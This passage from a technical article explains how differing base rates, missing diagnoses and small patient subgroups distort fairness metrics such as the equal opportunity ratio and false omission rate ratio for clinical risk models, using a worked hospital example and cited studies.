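| FPR | 20% | 40% | 2.2% | 10% |
| FOR | 4% | 4% | 7.4% | 10% |

| | Threshold 10% | Threshold 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Average odds difference | +0.20 | +0.19 |
| Equal opportunity ratio | 1.29 | 2.0 |
| False omission rate ratio | 1 | 1.36 |

This model estimates every patient's risk correctly and treats patients with the same risk alike. At the 10% threshold, it still falls outside the usual tolerances for average odds difference and equal opportunity ratio, and passes only on the false omission rate ratio. The hospital's original model passed on the first two metrics and failed on the third.

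The TPRs differ because the two groups' cases are distributed differently across risk levels. In the comparison group, 120 of the 200 cases are among patients with a 60% risk, whom the model flags at either threshold. In the reference group, 30 of the 100 cases are among patients with a 4% risk. The FORs are equal at the 10% threshold because every unflagged patient has the same risk. At 30%, patients with a 20% risk are also unflagged, and they make up a larger share of unflagged patients in the comparison group (300 of 800) than in the reference group (200 of 950).

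### Patients nowhere near the threshold

Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. The "margin" is the decision threshold, and a slightly different rule would change the decision only for patients near it. Error rates are averages over all patients with the outcome, or all those without it, including patients far from the margin.

Suppose the hospital extends testing to another 500 low-risk comparison patients, all at the 4% level. Twenty of them have the outcome, and the model flags none of the 500. The comparison group's TPR falls from 90% to 180/220, or 82%, and its FPR from 40% to 320/1,280, or 25%. The average odds difference drops from +0.20 to +0.08 and the equal opportunity ratio from 1.29 to 1.17. Both now pass, although the model's decisions for the original patients are unchanged. The false omission rate ratio stays at 1.

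In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) conclude that a model that measures each person's risk accurately should be expected to have unequal error rates whenever the distribution of risk differs between groups. They prefer to estimate risk as well as possible and then apply one threshold to everyone. Their argument assumes that errors are about equally harmful for all patients. It also requires good risk estimates because, as they acknowledge, a calibrated score can still discriminate if it relies on coarse information.

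A seemingly harmless difference in risk distributions can partly reflect a difference in care. Suppose that a blood test would split the 750 reference patients at the 4% level into 100 with a 25% risk and 650 with a risk below 1%, but the hospital seldom orders it for this group. With the test, the model would find another 25 cases and the reference group's TPR would be 95%. Without it, the predicted risk of 4% is still correct on average, so a calibration check would not reveal the missing information.

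### Camp's theorem

The pattern in the worked example holds for a wide class of models. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, proves it under two conditions:

- A given score means the same risk in both groups, and the risk rises with the score. The score does not have to be a probability, so a scale from 1 to 10 would do.
- Take the share of the higher-base-rate group that has a given score and divide it by the other group's share. This ratio must never fall as the score rises. In the example it is 0.67 at the 4% level, 1.5 at 20% and 4 at 60%.

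Statisticians call the condition on the ratio the monotone likelihood ratio property. For example, it holds for two normal distributions with the same spread and different means. An evaluator can check whether it holds from the model's scores. Camp cites evidence for it in data on reoffending, loans, police searches and law school admissions, but none of these data are medical.

If both conditions hold, then at any threshold that flags some patients but not others, the group with the higher base rate has a higher TPR, a higher FPR and an FOR at least as high. Restricting the comparison to patients with the outcome multiplies both groups' shares at each score by the same risk, so the ratio between those shares still rises with the score. A larger proportion of the higher-base-rate group's cases therefore lies above the threshold, which gives the higher TPR. The same reasoning applied to patients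 without the outcome gives the higher FPR. Among unflagged patients, the higher-base-rate group has relatively more people just below the threshold, so their average risk, and hence the FOR, is at least as high.

The signs of the three metrics follow. With the higher-base-rate group as the comparison group:

- Average odds difference is above 0, because it is half the sum of two positive gaps.
- Equal opportunity ratio is above 1, because the larger TPR is in the numerator.
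- False omission rate ratio is 1 or more.

If the comparison group has the lower base rate, each sign reverses. Because the TPR and FPR gaps have the same sign, they cannot cancel in the average odds difference as they do at the invented hospital. However, the two ratios will seem to contradict each other when both are above 1, because the equal opportunity ratio then favours the comparison group while the false omission rate ratio favours the reference group.

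Camp also proves that at least one of two gaps must reach a minimum size. With base rates of 10% and 20%, either the lower-base-rate group's missed-case rate is at least twice the other group's, or the higher-base-rate group's FPR is at least 1.125 times the other group's. The first minimum is the ratio of the base rates (20/10), and the second is the ratio of the shares of patients without the outcome (90/80). At the 10% threshold, the worked example exceeds both minimums, with factors of 3 and 2. At the 30% threshold, the missed-case rates are 70% and 40%, a factor of 1.75, which is below the minimum, but the FPRs differ by a factor of 4.5.

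These minimums are weak constraints when the outcome is rare. With base rates of 1% and 2%, the minimum ratio of false positive rates (FPRs) is 99/98, or about 1.01, so FPRs of 10% and 10.2% would meet it. A model can also meet the minimums and stay within the usual tolerances, because a very sensitive model can miss twice the share of cases in one group as in the other and still have an equal opportunity ratio close to 1.

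The theorem is more useful when the observed differences have the opposite signs from those it predicts. In the invented hospital, the comparison group has twice the base rate of the reference group but a lower TPR, which is impossible if both conditions hold. Khor and colleagues' colorectal cancer model shows the same pattern in real patients. Recurrence was more common among Hispanic patients than among white patients, but the model still missed a larger share of the recurrences in Hispanic patients. A higher base rate cannot by itself explain this pattern, so the first thing to check is whether a given score means the same risk in each group. The Mount Sinai figures all have the predicted signs.

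Camp warns evaluators against testing for the ratio condition before comparing error rates, using the theorem to set an expected range for the gaps, or treating it as an excuse not to check a model for harm. He thinks the theorem shows that these metrics are so sensitive to the distribution of risk that they measure unfairness poorly or not at all when that distribution differs between groups. That conclusion seems too strong for the false omission rate ratio in the worked example, which was 1 at the 10% threshold, but the ratio of 1.36 at the 30% threshold supports him.

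### When the error rates stay equal

Two groups with different base rates can have the same TPR and FPR, but then one of Camp's conditions must fail. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) work out when this happens by considering how the differences between the groups arose.

Under **label shift**, the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both. For example, a chest X-ray of a patient with pneumonia might show the same signs whatever the patient's group. A model that does not know the patient's group will then have the same TPR and FPR in both groups. But the same score will mean a higher risk in the group where the disease is more common, because a suspicious shadow is more likely to be pneumonia in that group. Telling the model each patient's group corrects the scores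 but makes the error rates unequal.

Under **covariate shift**, the groups differ in their risk factors, such as age or blood pressure, but patients with the same risk factors have the same risk whichever group they are in. A given score from the best possible model then corresponds to the same risk in both groups, but the model's error rates generally differ between them.

Pfohl and colleagues tested these predictions by simulation. For each way in which groups can differ, they generated 70,000 artificial patients, trained models on 50,000 of them and tested on the rest, with a threshold of 50%. In the label-shift simulation, the base rates were 50% and 10%. The results largely agreed with the theory. They did not calculate average odds difference, equal opportunity ratio or false omission rate ratio, but their published settings are enough to work out what a perfectly fitted model would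 score, with the higher-base-rate group as the comparison group:

| Simulated difference | Base rates | Average odds difference | Equal opportunity ratio | False omission rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift, model does not know the group | 50% and 10% | 0 | 1 | 7.1 |
| Label shift, model knows the group | 50% and 10% | +0.26 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Covariate shift | 50% and 28% | +0.47 | 13 | 1.5 |

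The top two rows describe the same patients. Adding group membership makes the predictions more accurate, but moves the average odds difference and equal opportunity ratio away from their targets while bringing the false omission rate ratio closer to its target. In the bottom row, the model finds 60% of cases in one group and about 4% in the other, because few patients in the lower-risk group reach a risk of 50%. None of these gaps comes from a shortage of data or poor training, so collecting data from more patients would not remove them.

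Calibrated scores, which mean the same risk in both groups, can also give equal error rates if the distributions do not meet the ratio condition. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, derive the conditions under which calibrated scores give equal error rates at any shared threshold, and report a method that removed the error gaps in COMPAS, the reoffending score, while keeping it calibrated. Suppose a model gives every reference patient a risk of either 2.7% or 30.8%, and every comparison patient a risk of either 5.9% or 50%. With base rates of 10% and 20%, these risks can all be correct while the model has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups at the 10% threshold. The false omission rate ratio is then 5.9/2.7, or about 2.2, so the difference in base rates appears in this metric instead of the error rates, as the impossibility results imply.

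### Evidence from health data

None of the studies described here both changed the base rate in patient records and measured all three metrics, so the evidence is indirect. It only partly fits the theory.

In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimated diabetes risk from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity, using a US health survey of 18,000 adults, and recommended screening above a risk of 1.5%. This threshold flagged 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients. It missed 1.7% of White patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes, so the missed-case rates differ by a factor of at least 17, while the equal opportunity ratio (Asian over White) is 1.02.

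The study does not report FPRs, but the flag rates constrain them. If between 5% and 15% of each group has diabetes, the FPR is 17 to 21 points higher for Asian patients, and the average odds difference is between 0.09 and 0.11, around the usual limit. The signs so far match Camp's prediction, but the false omission rate ratio does not. On the published figures, it is below 1 unless diabetes is about five times as common in Asian patients as in White patients. This may be chance, since only 7% of Asian patients went unflagged and hardly any of them had diabetes, but it is also a reason not to assume that real data will satisfy the theorem's conditions.

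In the lung-severity challenge reported in *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity*, nine teams built models to score lung damage from 0 to 24 on chest X-rays of 814 patients with COVID-19. The researchers counted scores above 4 as moderate or severe (279 patients) and compared each subgroup with the largest one in its category. Seven of the nine models had a TPR more than 10 percentage points lower for patients under 30, and seven had a gap that large for Black patients. In the weakest model, the gap for patients under 30 was 26 percentage points. Disease tended to be more severe in older and in White patients, so differences in base rates might account for these lower TPRs.

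Differences in disease frequency do not explain all of the results. The youngest patients also tended to have a higher FPR, although their lower base rate should have reduced it. Five of the models also had a lower TPR for patients aged 85 and over, who had more severe disease. Another possible cause is the training data provided to the teams, in which about 8% of patients were under 30 and 8% were Black, compared with 18% and 17% in the test set.

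The study notes that the TPR difference is mathematically independent of prevalence but can vary with it in practice, though it did not test this. It also suggests that when a condition is rarer in a subgroup, false positives become more likely and raise the FPR. This confuses the number of false positives with their rate. A subgroup with less disease has more healthy patients who could receive a false positive, but under Camp's conditions each is less likely to receive one.

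There is more evidence on diagnostic tests, where researchers have long debated whether sensitivity and specificity are fixed properties of a test. Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, examined 23 meta-analyses and found a statistically significant association between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity in eight of them. Specificity tended to be lower, and the FPR therefore higher, where prevalence was higher, as the theory predicts. Sensitivity showed no consistent trend.

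*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* reports that specificity falls by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point increase in prevalence. If the same held between two patient groups whose base rates differ by 10 points, the FPR would be roughly 1 to 5 points higher in the group with more disease. That alone would add at most about 0.025 to the average odds difference, far less than in the simulations. But these figures compare whole studies, which differ in much besides prevalence, and the mix of patients can matter more. In one example from the article, an exercise test for coronary artery disease had a positive likelihood ratio (the TPR divided by the FPR) of 17.0 in people with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140 and 3.8 in those with a higher one.

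Pfohl and colleagues propose a way to separate such causes. An evaluator reweights the whole population so that its risk factors match those of one subgroup, then checks whether the model still performs differently in that subgroup. They tried this on Californian census data rather than patient records. Differences in people's characteristics explained much of the performance gap between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted income, but generally did not when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance. They acknowledge that if a model fits badly for the kind of patient who is common in one group, reweighting will attribute the resulting gap to the group's characteristics rather than to the model.

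### Unrecorded cases

A difference in base rates can explain a gap in a metric between groups, but the gap may still reflect injustice. Camp writes that differences in the distribution of risk are "most commonly symptoms of actual differences between groups". But a group may really have more disease because its members are poorer or get worse care, and Pfohl and colleagues trace many racial differences in health to such causes. The recorded base rate may also be wrong.

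Chohlas-Wood and colleagues show how this can happen with diabetes. The survey gave everyone a blood test and asked whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with the disease. Their model, trained to predict only the doctor's diagnosis, underestimated the true risk in every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though race and ethnicity were among its predictors. The likely reason is that these patients had less access to a doctor who could diagnose them. A hospital that had only the diagnoses could have found the model well calibrated.

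The worked example in the table shows how missing cases affect each metric. The reference group's records are complete, the threshold is 10%, and only the comparison group's records change.

| Comparison group's records | Recorded base rate | TPR | FPR | FOR | Average odds difference | Equal opportunity ratio | False omission rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 20% | 90% | 40% | 4% | +0.20 | 1.29 | 1 |
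| Half of all cases missing | 10% | 90% | 46% | 2% | +0.23 | 1.29 | 0.5 |
| Half of the unflagged cases missing | 19% | 95% | 40% | 2% | +0.22 | 1.35 | 0.5 |

In the middle row, doctors overlook flagged and unflagged cases equally often. The TPR does not change, because its numerator and denominator both halve. The FPR rises, because 90 correct flags now count as false alarms. The FOR and the false omission rate ratio both halve. The disease is actually twice as common in the comparison group, and unflagged patients in both groups have the same risk. An evaluator would conclude instead that the disease is equally common in both groups and that unflagged patients are safer in the comparison group than in the reference group.

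The bottom row is probably more typical of a model already in use, because a flag leads to further tests that reveal the disease. Only unflagged cases go unrecorded, so the measured TPR is too high. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* describes a similar problem in screening trials. Under its assumptions, misclassified cases inflated the observed sensitivity of a single test by 14% whatever the prevalence, while the bias in specificity grew with prevalence. If two groups had the same proportion of misclassified cases but different base rates, the equal opportunity ratio could therefore be about right even when the average odds difference was biased.

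Undiagnosed cases can also hide a disparity, as the 100 missed comparison patients did in the section on the equal opportunity ratio. Counting them in the invented hospital's records raises the comparison group's base rate from 20% to 30% and lowers the equal opportunity ratio below the four-fifths limit. It also moves the average odds difference from 0 to −0.07, which still passes, and raises the false omission rate ratio from 3.56 to 7.7. The hospital could not find these missing cases from its own records. It would have to test a sample of patients from both groups, including unflagged patients, as the diabetes survey did with its blood tests.

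## What small patient groups do to each metric

A hospital can test its model on only a sample of the patients it will treat, even if it records every case, and another sample would give somewhat different rates. The size of the difference depends less on how many patients are in a group than on how many of them are used to calculate a particular rate.

Suppose the invented comparison group had 100 patients instead of 1,000, with the same rates. The model would flag 14 of the 20 patients with the outcome, miss the other six, and flag 16 of the 80 patients without it. If it flagged one more patient with the outcome, the TPR would rise from 70% to 75%.

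### Standard errors and intervals

The standard error of a result is its typical distance from the value that an unlimited number of patients would give. For a rate *p* measured on *n* patients, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and its square is the variance. Average odds difference combines four rates, so its standard error is

½ × √(sum of the variances of the two TPRs and the two FPRs)

With 100 comparison patients, the standard error is ½ × √(0.0105 + 0.00016 + 0.0020 + 0.00001), or 0.056. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.11, on either side of the result. If the hospital repeated the evaluation on many new samples, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.

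Ratios need a different scale, because a ratio cannot fall below 0 but has no upper limit. Statisticians therefore use its natural logarithm, on which halving and doubling are steps of equal size. If a rate is *a* patients out of *n*, then

standard error of ln(ratio) = √[(1/*a* − 1/*n*) for the comparison group + (1/*a* − 1/*n*) for the reference group]

For the equal opportunity ratio, *a* is the number of true positives and *n* is the number of patients with the outcome. For the false omission rate ratio, *a* is the number of missed cases and *n* is the number of unflagged patients. The lower limit of the interval is the ratio divided by *e* to the power of 1.96 standard errors, and the upper limit is the ratio multiplied by the same number. With 100 comparison patients, the standard error for the equal opportunity ratio is √(1/14 − 1/20 + 1/800 − 1/1,000) = 0.147. *e* to the power of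 1.96 standard errors is then 1.33, so the interval runs from 0.875/1.33 to 0.875 × 1.33.

| Metric | Value | 95% interval, 1,000 comparison patients | 95% interval, 100 comparison patients | Count that limits precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average odds difference | 0 | −0.04 to 0.04 | −0.11 to 0.11 | Patients with or without the outcome, whichever are fewer |
| Equal opportunity ratio | 0.875 | 0.80 to 0.96 | 0.66 to 1.17 | Patients with the outcome |
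| False omission rate ratio | 3.56 | 2.7 to 4.7 | 1.6 to 7.7 | Missed cases |

In the smaller group, the 20 patients with the outcome make up a fifth of the patients but account for 83% of the variance of the average odds difference. When most patients are ill, as in some chest X-ray datasets, the small number of healthy patients limits the precision instead.

Small patient groups most affect the conclusions that the equal opportunity ratio can support. With 1,000 comparison patients, the hospital can conclude that the model finds a smaller share of cases in the comparison group. With 100, the data are compatible with a clear failure of the four-fifths rule and with a TPR 17% higher than the reference group's. The false omission rate ratio has a much wider interval, but the gap is so large that even six missed cases place the ratio above 1.25.

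A more accurate model makes the false omission rate ratio less precise because it leaves fewer missed cases to count. If the model found 19 of the 20 cases in the smaller group, the multiplier would shrink to 1.11 for the equal opportunity ratio but grow to about 7 for the false omission rate ratio. In Khor and colleagues' colorectal cancer study, the model missed about seven recurrences among white patients, and that small count alone implies a multiplier of about 2.1. The ratio of 5.3 for Hispanic patients could therefore be anywhere from 2.5 to 11, even if their own false omission rate were known exactly.

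The Mount Sinai cancer study had far more data. For Black and White patients, its published rates give 95% intervals of about 0.01 to 0.05 for the average odds difference, 0.98 to 1.08 for the equal opportunity ratio and 1.3 to 1.7 for the false omission rate ratio. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain why the metrics disagree. The study excluded Native American patients, so it provides no evidence about them.

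### Gaps that chance creates

Sampling noise raises the average odds difference as often as it lowers it. If a model had the same underlying true-positive and false-positive rates in two groups, the results from many small samples would scatter around 0. Other measures are statistically biased, meaning that chance shifts them in one direction on average. The average absolute odds difference, for example, is biased upward because it drops the signs, so every chance gap counts as positive. It averages about 0.05 for a comparison group of 20 cases and 80 other patients when both groups have an underlying true-positive rate of 80% and false-positive rate of 10%.

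Comparing the smallest TPR with the largest also biases the ratio downward. Suppose five groups each have 20 patients with the outcome and the model's true TPR is 80% in all of them. By chance, the model will find about 14 cases in the group with the lowest observed TPR and 18 in the group with the highest. The expected ratio of the smallest TPR to the largest is about 0.77, and in about 62% of samples the ratio falls below 0.80 and fails the four-fifths rule, even though the true ratio is 1. With 200 cases in each group, the expected ratio is about 0.92.

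Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six measures of disparity across many groups, including the largest-minus-smallest gap and the largest-over-smallest ratio. They simulated 5,000 people split equally into 5 to 150 groups, with 1,000 repetitions for each setting. All six measures overstated the true disparity, and the overstatement grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. A model can therefore appear less fair by language than by age simply because the data have more language groups than age bands.

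For one of the six, the variance of the groups' rates, they derived the size of the error:

expected observed variance = true variance between groups + average sampling variance within groups

In the five-group example, the true variance is 0 and the sampling variance of each TPR is 0.8 × 0.2/20 = 0.008. Sampling noise alone would give the observed TPRs a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Subtracting 0.008 from their observed variance corrects the estimate on average.

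This correction fails when combined with the bootstrap, a common method of finding intervals. An analyst repeatedly samples the observed patients with replacement, recalculates the metric for each new sample and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of results. Resampling adds noise to the noise already in the data, which nearly doubles the sampling variance. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups averaging 50 people each, with equal true performance. The bootstrap interval for the corrected variance missed the true value of 0 in all 1,000 runs, while the interval from an estimator that subtracts both sources of noise included it in over 99%. When the groups truly differed, the intervals included the true value in 60% to 68% of runs with one correction and 93% to 95% with two.

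For a model trained on US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, the uncorrected intervals indicated differences in TPR among races and among age groups, but the double-corrected intervals included 0. The oldest age group made up only 0.1% of the test set. The corrected variance is a good check on whether many small groups differ at all, but it does not identify the group that fares worst and has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule.

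### When the model misses nobody

Very small counts cause problems even with two groups. Suppose the comparison group has 70 unflagged patients and a true FOR of 2%. The chance that none of the 70 has the outcome is 0.98⁷⁰, or 24%. The false omission rate ratio would then be 0, wrongly suggesting that unflagged patients in this group have no risk. The standard error formula would also fail, because it divides by the number of missed cases. Even if the true FOR were more than twice as high, at 4.2%, one sample in 20 would have no missed cases.

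The ratio also moves in jumps. If the reference group's FOR is 2% as well, the ratio is 0 with no missed cases, 0.71 with one and 1.43 with two. No possible count gives a ratio between 0.80 and 1.25, so the model fails the usual test however fair it is.

Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, call this uneven movement "jaggedness" and count the ways to divide patients among true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. For a group of *n* patients, there are (*n* + 3)(*n* + 2)(*n* + 1)/6 possible tables. In *n* + 1 of them nobody has the outcome, so the TPR is undefined, and in another *n* + 1 the model flags everybody, so the FOR is undefined. For 20 patients, each rate is undefined in 21 of 1,771 tables, or 1.2%. But the tables are not equally likely. If the base rate is 5%, a random group of 20 patients has a 36% chance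 of containing nobody with the outcome. Software that then reports 0 or silently drops the group can change the result of an audit.

MATCH, a proposed test of whether a small group's result is unusual, gives the probability of a value at least as low as the observed one, or at least as high, if the group had the reference group's rates. The 100-patient version of the invented group illustrates the principle if its 20 cases and 70 unflagged patients are held fixed. At the reference TPR of 80%, the model would find 14 or fewer of the cases in about 20% of samples, which is unremarkable. At the reference FOR of 2.4%, it would miss six or more cases among the unflagged patients in fewer than 1% of samples. The test treats the reference group's rates as exact, which is reasonable for 10,000 patients but not for a small reference group.

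Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate how large a group must be for any result to reveal a disparity in the share of people who receive favourable predictions. If a model gives 90% of people unfavourable predictions, a group needs at least 35 members, all with unfavourable predictions, before the data can show that the group is at a disadvantage. By the same reasoning, the invented hospital would need about 150 unflagged comparison patients to show that their FOR was lower than the reference group's 2.4%, even if none of them had the outcome. To show that the comparison group's TPR was higher than the reference group's 80%, it would need at least 17 comparison patients with the outcome, all of them flagged.

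### Small groups in clinical studies

A large dataset can still contain almost none of the patients who matter for a metric. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) used 755,322 outpatient visits at UMass Memorial Health to predict suicide attempts within 90 days. Attempts followed only 0.15% of the visits. The primary care test set included 3,698 visits by Black patients but only one Black patient with an attempt, and the mental health care test set had twelve such patients.

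With one case, the TPR for Black patients can only be 0% or 100%. The primary care model chosen for the fairness analysis detected 44% of all attempts. If it was equally sensitive for every patient, it had a 56% chance of missing that one patient. The ratio of the smaller TPR to the larger would be 0 if the model missed the patient and about 0.44 if it didn't, so it would fail the four-fifths rule either way.

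The TPR ratios by race, labeled "equalized odds ratio" in the paper, were below 0.60 for all models. Josselyn and colleagues describe the results as unfair to Black patients and consistent with earlier research, though they warn that the counts are small. The earlier research may well be right, but a result based on one patient doesn't add evidence for it.

One study merged Asian, Native American and Pacific Islander patients with patients of unknown race into a single "other" group. Merging gives a more stable estimate, but it can hide opposite errors in the combined groups. Patients of unknown race made about 80% of the merged group's primary care test visits, so a good true positive rate for "other" would be very weak evidence of how the model performs for Native American patients.

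Other researchers leave small groups out. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis*, tested a method for reducing bias on four collections of medical images. For late age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, they did not compare races because the Black subgroup was too small to study reliably. Only 25 of the 2,252 images from Black participants showed the disease, and each test used a fifth of the data. Leaving out the comparison avoided a misleading number, but it also means the paper provides no evidence of whether the model works for Black patients. A reader who sees only the favourable results for age and sex could easily overlook this gap.

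Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, kept the small groups and reported intervals. They predicted readmission within 30 days from US hospital records of patients with diabetes. The test set had 20,203 hospital stays, of which 2,254 led to readmission. They divided the smallest TPR among racial groups by the largest, and resampled the test set 500 times, preserving its mix of outcomes and races:

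| Model | Smallest TPR / largest TPR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional random forest | 0.444 | 0.222 to 0.685 |
| Random forest with information on missing data and weights by race | 0.291 | 0.097 to 0.545 |

The intervals are wide despite more than 2,000 readmissions in total, because the ratio depends on the groups with the highest and lowest TPRs. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An warn that such ratios can be unstable when small groups have few positive outcomes, and they interpret them together with subgroup counts and other measures. They still conclude that the modified model made TPRs less equal. The two models' intervals overlap heavily, but this does not settle whether the ratio changed, because both models were tested on the same patients. An interval for the change in the ratio would be more informative.

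Both intervals lie below 0.80, but this does not by itself establish a failure of the four-fifths rule. The smallest-over-largest ratio is biased downwards in small groups, and resampling carries that bias into the interval. The true ratio may be closer to 1 than the interval suggests.

The 20,203 stays came from 14,304 patients, and stays by the same patient are not independent evidence of how a model treats a group. The formulas for standard errors assume independent observations, so applying them to stays usually gives confidence intervals that are too narrow. Resampling whole patients, with all their stays, is safer.

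### Bootstrap, priors and borrowed data

The bootstrap and the formulas give almost the same intervals for groups of moderate size, but both can be badly wrong for very small groups. Ferrara and colleagues show this for the gap in positive prediction rates between a subgroup and everyone else, again using income data. The table gives 95% intervals from one formula and two other methods.

| People in the subgroup | Formula | Bootstrap | Bayesian, flat prior |
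|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.190 to 0.488 |
| 12 | −0.271 to 0.041 | −0.203 to 0.073 | −0.176 to 0.176 |
| 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.097 | −0.130 to −0.098 | −0.127 to −0.097 |

The two people in the smallest group evidently both received a negative prediction, so every resample of them gives a rate of 0, and the bootstrap interval reflects only the uncertainty about everyone else. As a result, the two patients seem to provide more precise evidence than the 1,522. The same would happen with the 70 unflagged patients if none of them had the outcome, since every resample would give a ratio of 0.

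A Bayesian analysis avoids this by starting from a prior, which specifies how plausible different rates are before seeing the data, and updating it with the observed counts. A flat prior treats all combinations of rates as equally plausible. For 70 unflagged patients and no missed cases, it gives an interval of 0.04% to 5.1% for the FOR. Against a reference FOR of exactly 2%, the ratio could be from 0.02 to 2.5. This range describes what the hospital knows much better than a ratio of 0 does.

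The drawback is that in tiny groups the prior largely determines the result. For the group of two, a flat prior gives considerable weight to high rates, so its interval excludes even the observed gap of about −0.20. A prior based on the training data gives an interval of −0.240 to 0.014. With 1,522 people, the choice of prior hardly matters.

Ferrara and colleagues recommend the formula when all the relevant counts are at least 30 and the Bayesian method otherwise. They prove that the formula approach works for any smooth function of the proportions of patients in each category. This includes all three metrics as long as no denominator is zero, but their experiments tested only prediction rates and TPRs. The intervals for TPR gaps were wider, as expected from the smaller counts.

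Across 20 random splits of the same data, a small group's observed gap sometimes fell within a fixed limit of ±0.1 in about half the splits and outside it in the rest. The interval-based test usually gave more consistent results. In a large group, it could also detect a small but real gap that the fixed limit missed.

Briscoe and colleagues propose a correction called cross-prior smoothing. It adds the equivalent of 5 to 20 imaginary patients to the small group, divided among the four categories in the same proportions as everyone outside the group. They tested it on data about income and criminal reoffending by drawing samples of 5 to 150 people from larger groups, a million times for each size. The smoothed metrics were closer on average to the full group's values in every experiment. They advise taking these proportions from at least 100 people, since a smaller reference group has sampling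 problems of its own.

Smoothing lowers average error, but it also makes a model look fairer by pulling the groups' results closer together. Adding 20 imaginary reference patients to the invented comparison group of 100 reduces the false omission rate ratio from 3.56 to 3.07, although the model has not changed. This effect is stronger in smaller groups.

Their example from COMPAS, a reoffending score, shows when borrowing from other groups is risky. The published proportions give a TPR of 21% for Black defendants and 19% for everyone else, so the other groups' TPR is a fair estimate. But the FORs are 38% and 28%, because Black defendants reoffended at a higher rate. An auditor with few Black defendants in the data would start from an FOR that was ten points too low. Base rates also differ between many patient groups, so smoothing seems safer for the equal opportunity ratio than for the false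 omission rate ratio. Reporting the unsmoothed counts alongside the result would let readers judge how much of it came from other patients.

### A wide interval is not evidence of fairness

Researchers often test whether a gap differs from 0 and treat a non-significant result as a sign that the model is fair. This practice favors small studies, which are less likely to detect a real disparity. In the 100-patient version of the invented group, the equal opportunity ratio does not differ significantly from 1. The hospital would be wrong to call the model fair, since a ratio of 0.66 is also compatible with the data.

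Conahan, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Easy ensemble classifier-group and intersectional fairness and threshold (EEC-GIFT)*, used such a rule for models that select smokers for lung cancer screening. They compared the TPRs of Black and White smokers in the test set of a US screening trial and considered a model fair if the gap was not significant. They drew 500 samples, each containing 80% of the test data, and applied a *t*-test to the 500 gaps:

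| Model | Average TPR gap | 95% interval | *P*-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with bias reduction | 0.0081 | −0.059 to 0.072 | below 0.001 | Biased |
| Ensemble model with bias reduction | 0.0034 | −0.070 to 0.067 | 0.07 | Unbiased |

The two intervals are almost the same, and both include gaps of six points in either direction, so the data cannot distinguish the models. The *t*-test gave different results for them because it treated the 500 overlapping samples as 500 independent studies. Resampling more makes the *P*-value smaller without adding patients, so with 5,000 samples and the same average gap, the ensemble model would have failed too. The number of Black smokers with lung cancer limits the comparison, and the published percentages imply there were only about 85 in the training half of the trial.

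An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator decides in advance which gaps are small enough to accept and concludes that the groups are comparable only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that range. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments of Machine Learning*, a 2026 paper on healthcare models, sets out this approach for several rates, including the missed-case rate and the FOR. It uses 90% intervals, which correspond to a 5% risk of error at each end of the accepted range.

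The invented hospital accepts ratios from 0.80 to 1.25. With 1,000 comparison patients, the 90% interval for the equal opportunity ratio is 0.81 to 0.95, so the TPR is lower in the comparison group, but by an amount that the hospital had agreed to accept. With 100 patients, the interval is 0.69 to 1.11 and the test is inconclusive. The interval for the false omission rate ratio lies entirely above the accepted range at both group sizes. The average odds difference stays within its ±0.1 limit at both sizes because the gaps in TPR and FPR cancel, a weakness of the metric that this method does not correct.

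Testing many groups raises the risk of finding gaps that aren't real. An auditor who checked three metrics in ten groups for significant gaps at the 5% level would expect one or two false alarms even if the model performed equally well in every group. Choosing the main comparison before seeing the results reduces that risk.

### Planning for enough patients

The standard errors also show how many patients an evaluation needs. Suppose a model has a true TPR of 80% and a true FPR of 10% in both groups, and the base rates are equal. The table gives the approximate comparison group size needed for an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test, assuming the reference group is large enough that its sampling error is negligible.

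| Metric and accepted range | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Average odds difference, −0.1 to 0.1 | 360 patients | 3,400 patients |
| Equal opportunity ratio, 0.80 to 1.25 | 430 patients | 4,300 patients |
| False omission rate ratio, 0.80 to 1.25 | 8,400 patients | 86,000 patients |

The equal opportunity ratio requires about 43 patients with the outcome. The false omission rate ratio requires about 170 missed cases, or about 850 patients with the outcome, because the model misses only one case in five. A hospital that wants to show equal false omission rates for a rare disease in a small minority will probably need data from other hospitals. But the false omission rate depends on base rates and recording practices, which can vary between hospitals.

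An evaluator who already has a large dataset can measure the effect of group size directly. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes a procedure in which the researchers rebuilt their models with 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of a subgroup's data and recalculated the fairness result each time. A second version reduced the whole dataset in the same steps. Comparing the two can help distinguish the effect of having few patients in one group from that of having little data overall.

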